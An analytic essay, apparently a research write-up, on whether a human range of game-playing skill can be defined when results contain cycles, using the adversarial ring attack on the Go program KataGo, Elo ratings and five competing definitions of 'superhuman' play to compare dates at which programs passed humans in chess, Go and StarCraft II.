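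Another defence is that the cycle does not consist of three strong players, because the adversary has almost no general skill. That is true of the adversary, but Pelrine is also strong at ordinary Go, and a cycle with him in the adversary's place has three strong players. Top professionals would presumably beat Pelrine, Pelrine beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who play normally. This cycle would disappear if the professionals learned the ring attack, since they could then beat that version of KataGo too. It is a cycle among particular ways of playing, which is what the hypothesis is about, but it may not last as a cycle among people.

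Tseng and colleagues' results offer some support for the hypothesis, because retraining made KataGo harder to attack. An adversary trained for about 2,200 chip-days won 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits in 2022, while one trained for about 3,700 chip-days won 75 percent against the May 2024 network. However, KataGo had trained on ring positions in the meantime, so the comparison does not show that general improvement at Go removes weaknesses.

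Extra search is a cleaner comparison because it makes the same network stronger without teaching it about rings. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97 percent at 4,096 visits to 72 percent at ten million, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But that adversary had never trained against more than about 131,000 visits, and one that had might do better. A fairer test would be to train a new adversary against each of several increasingly strong programs, none of them already trained on the attack, and measure how much training each adversary needed to win half its games. If the hypothesis is right about play at this level, that amount should rise steeply with the program's strength.

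## Whether a human range can be defined

In 2022 KataGo could beat the best professionals but lose to a strong amateur who knew its weakness, so it is hard to say whether it was above the human range. A sceptic could reply that there is no such range:

1. A range is a stretch of a line, so it needs an order from weaker to stronger players.
2. An order needs transitive results.
3. Results among humans and programs contain cycles.
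4. So there is no human range for a program to be below, within or above.

This argument is about whether people and programs can be placed on a single scale of skill. It does not depend on which people mark the ends of the human range.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is stronger than some claims require. We can show that a program is above every human by comparing it with each of them, without ranking the humans. Suppose champion A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The three have no order, but a program that beats all of them is still above them. The claim that a program is *within* the human range does require at least a rough order among the humans.

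The second premise is true only of an order that agrees with who usually beats whom, which requires transitivity. Players can always be ordered by their average scores against a fixed group of opponents, even when there are cycles. But Hamilton and colleagues proved that without transitivity, ratings depend on who plays whom, so an order by average applies only to a particular pool and schedule.

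The third premise is true, but some cycles span a much wider range of strength than others. Lanctot and colleagues cite Go programs and human chess records as violations of transitivity. The Go evidence is solid, but luck could explain much of the chess evidence, and the best-supported cycles among humans involve competitors of similar strength. Czarnecki and colleagues also expect cycles to cause more trouble for learning programs than for people.

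Even an order based on who beats whom can still exist despite some cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that every finite game has the strict layers described earlier, although some games have only one. Suppose 1,000 players are perfectly ranked except that numbers 400, 401 and 402 beat one another in a cycle. Those three share a layer, and each of the other 997 players has a separate layer. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if cycles merge most of the layers.

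### An expert, a program, a professional and a beginner

A simplified version of the KataGo case has four players and no luck:

| Player | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the exploit | KataGo, beginner | Professional |
| KataGo | Professional, beginner | Expert |
| Professional | Expert, beginner | KataGo |
| Beginner | Nobody | Everyone else |

Sorting the players into strict layers puts the expert, KataGo and the professional level at the top and the beginner below. Nash clustering gives the same result, because the equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of the top three and zero to the beginner, who forms a second cluster. Both methods find an order, but they place KataGo level with two of the humans.

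An average over many ordinary players gives a different answer. Suppose the pool consists of the expert, the professional and 1,000 people who have never heard of the exploit. KataGo beats all 1,000, the professional beats 990 of them and the expert beats 900. If we treat each player's opponents as equally rated, Elo's formula puts KataGo about 1,200 points above its opponents, the professional about 800 and the expert about 380. KataGo has a finite rating only because it lost one game. No finite rating makes Elo's predictions match the results of a player who wins every game.

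KataGo's lead over the professional looks large, but it depends on how few people in the pool know the exploit. If eleven experts knew it instead of one, the professional would have the higher average score, even though KataGo would still beat the professional in every game. Both score so close to 100 percent that a few extra losses decide which is ahead.

Suppose the professional learns the exploit and starts beating KataGo. The cycle disappears, and the order becomes professional, expert, KataGo, beginner. KataGo falls from joint first to third, although the program has not changed. In the pool with one expert, losing to a second player lowers KataGo from about 1,200 points to about 1,080, and it stays first on average. An order based on who beats whom therefore depends on what people know at the time.

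### Five definitions of "above"

"Above the human range" could mean at least five things, and KataGo meets some of these definitions but not others:

| Definition | What someone has to measure | KataGo in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average: it scores higher than any human against a fixed human population | Results against a list of people, with a weight for each | Above, by an estimated 655 Elo points |
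| Match: it beats the best human in an ordinary match | One match under agreed conditions | Almost certainly above |
| Preparation: no human can beat it after study and repeated play | Many games between motivated experts and an unchanging program | Not above |
| Cluster: it is in a higher Nash cluster than every human | Results for every pairing in the pool | Level with the best humans |
| Every opponent: it does at least as well as the best human against each opponent | Results for both against every possible opponent | Not above |

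The 655-point estimate rests on ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90 percent of its games against the world's best player, but they acknowledge that the record is consistent with a true win rate as low as 83 percent. At 83 percent, KataGo's lead would shrink by about 120 points, but on average it would still be far above any human.

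An average score can mislead when most of the population is weak. Suppose the population is 990 amateurs and 10 professionals. A program beats every amateur and loses every game to every professional, so it scores 99 percent. The best human wins 98 percent of games against the amateurs and 60 percent against the professionals, for an average of 97.6 percent. By this definition the program is above the human range, even though every professional beats it.

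Matches are easier to arrange, but they are short and test only one pairing. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Three decisive games always leave one side ahead, so an equally strong opponent would have beaten Kasparov half the time. AI Impacts therefore cautions that the match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. A longer match would reduce the role of luck but would not reveal a cycle, because KataGo in the four-player example could beat the professional a thousand times and still lose to the expert.

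The preparation definition accounts for people's ability to learn. Wang and colleagues point out that people can play a program repeatedly and adjust while the program stays the same, so in a sense they can attack it as a trained adversary does. Kellin Pelrine's wins show that KataGo at that time failed this test.

It is much harder to show that a program passes. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. For about three years, KataGo would have appeared to satisfy the preparation definition. The definition is also too strict if a single win counts as beating the program. A human who is a 10-to-1 underdog in every game has about a 94 percent chance of winning at least one of 30 games. A sensible version would require the human to win more than half of a long series.

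### How much access the human should have

A test that lets humans prepare also needs a limit on what they may know about the program, because without one a definition of superhuman AI can become impossible to satisfy. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) calls a general-purpose AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. Ismail proves that no such AI can exist if the human can read its strategy and respond as well as possible, while the AI cannot predict the human.

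The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing increases the total prize, and stopping ends the game and gives the player who stops a larger share. The player with the last turn does best by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. In experiments with long versions of the game, however, most people continue at first and earn more as a result.

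This leaves the AI with no good option. If it usually stops on the first turn, it earns less than ordinary people do, so experts would judge its play below average. If it often continues, a human who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and earn more on average than the AI does.

The proof does not cover Go or chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Those games have an unexploitable strategy, but no program is known to play full-size Go perfectly, and the poker programs described earlier lost heavily to an opponent that knew their strategies. If a definition gives people unlimited time and access to a program, the program has to be nearly perfect to pass, not just much better than every human.

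### Clusters and dominance

Nash clusters can rank a program above a human who always beats it. In the earlier example, X beats rock but is in a lower cluster than rock, paper and scissors. If X is the only human in the pool and the other three are programs, rock counts as above the human range even though it always loses to X. If we remove paper and scissors from the pool, X moves to the top. The human range under the cluster definition therefore depends on which other programs are in the pool.

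The most demanding standard requires an AI to do at least as well as the best human against every opponent. KataGo lost 97 percent of its games against the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, but novices can beat that adversary, and top professionals presumably could too. By this standard, KataGo was not above the professionals, or even above the novices who beat the adversary.

A perfect player can also fail this standard. The imaginary chess player that takes every draw may score only 50 percent against a beginner whom a grandmaster would always beat. Among humans, a champion with one awkward opponent might not count as "above" a much weaker player who has no trouble with that opponent. A program that did meet the standard would be above the human range for any choice of opponents. But the standard leaves many pairs of players unranked, including some that differ hugely in ordinary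 strength.

### How well an approximate order works

A single rating can still be a good summary if most pairings involve a large difference in skill. Suppose ratings in a population are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 points, and the cyclic terms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60. For two players chosen at random, the cyclic term makes the lower-rated player the favourite about 4.5 percent of the time. Among leading players whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 30, the same cyclic terms would do so about 30 percent of the time.

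Tang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why Elo often forecasts well even though all their real datasets violate its assumptions. They show that its updates are a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for learning from one observation at a time. Over many games, Elo's average penalty for wrong forecasts approaches that of the best fixed set of ratings chosen with hindsight. This holds even if skills change or the results do not follow Elo's formula. In their experiments, rating systems that predicted games better also tended to put more pairs of players in the right order.

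This guarantee compares Elo only with other single-number ratings, so it is of little use if no set of ratings fits the results well. It also covers only the games that people actually play, so a rating can predict nearly all of KataGo's ordinary games correctly and still be wrong about a pairing that someone deliberately sought out.

Testers could state the error as the width, in rating points, of the widest cycle. They would first fit ratings to everyone and find the cycles that luck is unlikely to explain. The width of each cycle is the difference between its highest and lowest members' ratings.

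For KataGo, the cycle through a top professional and Pelrine, a human who used the exploit, is at least 655 points wide, plus the gap between Pelrine and the best human. The cycle that includes the adversary, a program trained to exploit KataGo, is at least 2,500 points wide. Because the width depends on which opponents are included, the report should state which ones the testers considered.

The widest cycle misses some errors, because ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, the widest cycle is zero, but Elo puts B about 77 points above A, who usually beats B. Reporting the widest *upset* as well would show this error. The widest upset is the largest rating gap across which the lower-rated player wins more than half the games, which is about 77 points in this example.

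Both measures can only grow as testers examine more pairings against the same ratings, so testers should also report how thoroughly they searched and in what proportion of pairings the lower-rated player is the favourite. Without that proportion, one extreme exception would look the same as thousands of smaller ones. A fair summary of the 2022 KataGo might be that it was about 655 points above the best human in ordinary play, that the higher-rated player was the favourite in nearly every ordinary pairing, and that the widest known upset spanned at least 2,500 points.

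### Whether the range is narrow, wide or ill-defined

Arguments about the width of the human range often assume that a line exists and disagree about its units. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that places a "village idiot" and Einstein close together on an intelligence scale. People who think the range is narrow point out that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or other possible minds. This comparison measures the distance between designs, or the effort needed to get from one to another. It fits none of the five definitions because it does not use anyone's results.

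A commenter in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* uses measurements to argue that the human range is narrow. The commenter cites a 1935 work in which the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every 1,000 people at abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. Because Wechsler compared raw performance rather than results against opponents, his comparison can't contain cycles.

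Another commenter cites an experiment in which subjects learned to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, children aged four to six needed 760 and the best humans needed 138. The gap between the children and the best humans is 622 trials, slightly less than the 710 between the monkeys and the children. But the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. The order is the same either way, but the human range looks much wider when measured by ratios than by differences.

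AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide because performance varies a great deal and programs took decades to cross it in several games. Chess programs needed roughly forty years to rise from a rating of 1300 to 2800. This argument relies on something like the average definition, since a rating represents performance against a pool of players. AI Impacts then measures the range in years of progress. It acknowledges that board games may be unusual and that there is no good overall measure for comparing different kinds of mind.

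Units matter here too. The post that started the discussion suggests that the gap in chess between the median human and Magnus Carlsen is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and an unintelligent one. AI Impacts' chess page gives 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2882 for Carlsen's peak. That puts Carlsen 1,382 points above the average player, who is 700 above the beginner, so the upper gap is only about twice the lower one. As odds of winning, the gaps are about 2,850 to 1 and 56 to 1, and the first figure is about 50 times the second. (The average chess player is also better at chess than the median human, who may hardly play.)

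Others deny that there is a meaningful scale for intelligence as a whole. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They argue that any way of listing and weighting all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary, so two equally plausible scales could rank the same systems differently. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) also rejects a natural ordering of intelligences, on the grounds that each kind suits its own environment.

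The problem remains even if the systems can be ranked perfectly on every task. Suppose systems A, B and C finish in that order on one task, B, C and A on a second, and C, A and B on a third. A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Weighting the tasks would produce an order, but different weights would put different systems first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection therefore applies mainly to the average definition, which needs weights. The objection is weaker when one system does better on every task, since any positive weights would then give the same order. In a single game such as Go, opponents take the place of tasks, and almost any weighting of ordinary human opponents would put KataGo above the best professional. The choice of weights affects that order only when the opponents include enough people who know the exploit.

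Chilson and Schwitzgebel also would not treat one strange failure as proof that a system lacks general ability. They compare such failures to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are unintelligent. On this view, KataGo's trouble with rings is a blind spot in a very strong player. That is a good reason not to measure overall strength by the preparation definition, but anyone who relies on a program against determined opponents still needs to know its blind spots.

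### How the definition changes the date

The date at which a program "passed" humans also depends on the definition:

| Game | Average or rating | Match | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2005 or 2006 | 1997 | No established date |
| Go | 2017 | 2017 | Not by KataGo in 2022 |
| StarCraft II | Not by AlphaStar in 2019 | 2018, against a player who was not the best | No established date |

In chess, a program's rating passed the highest human rating about nine years after the match with Kasparov. AI Impacts dates this to 2006, using the Swedish rating list. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but gives 2005, for the program Shredder 9.

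It is uncertain how ratings on the Swedish list correspond to human ratings, but this matters less than the choice of definition. The best program on the list was rated 1631 in 1984, so the top rating rose by an average of about 58 points a year up to 2006. At that rate, raising or lowering the whole list by 100 points would move the crossing by less than two years. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been if top players could not learn from programs, but this does not change the date, because the leading program's rating in 2006 was above even Carlsen's later peak.

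Under the match definition, AI left the human range in Go in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. AI Impacts also dates top human-level play to 2017, based on the chain of results described earlier. Under the preparation definition, AI left the human range later, if at all. Someone using that definition in 2021 might reasonably have concluded that KataGo had already done so, but would have had to withdraw the claim after the exploit became known. Later versions are harder to attack, but nobody has shown that a well-prepared professional could not beat them.

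In StarCraft II, whether AI has surpassed humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Korzekwa (2020) compares players by their ability to beat one another and dates the crossing to 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa. MaNa was not the best human player, having apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, and Korzekwa says the win does not show that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. The final version in 2019 ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, but some humans were still ahead of it. On Atari, the result depends on how scores are averaged, since by 2018 programs had passed the human baseline on a plain average but only tied with it under equilibrium weights.

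These differences do not undermine AI Impacts' claim that programs took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go. If chess programs reached beginner level in 1957, they took 40 years to cross the range by the match definition and 49 by rating. Go programs passed beginners by 1987, so the crossing took at least 30 years if it ended in 2017 and at least 35 if it had not ended by 2022. The choice of definition matters more when progress is fast. AI Impacts estimates that programs took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best humans at the quiz show Jeopardy! A nine-year uncertainty, as in chess, would be several times longer than that.
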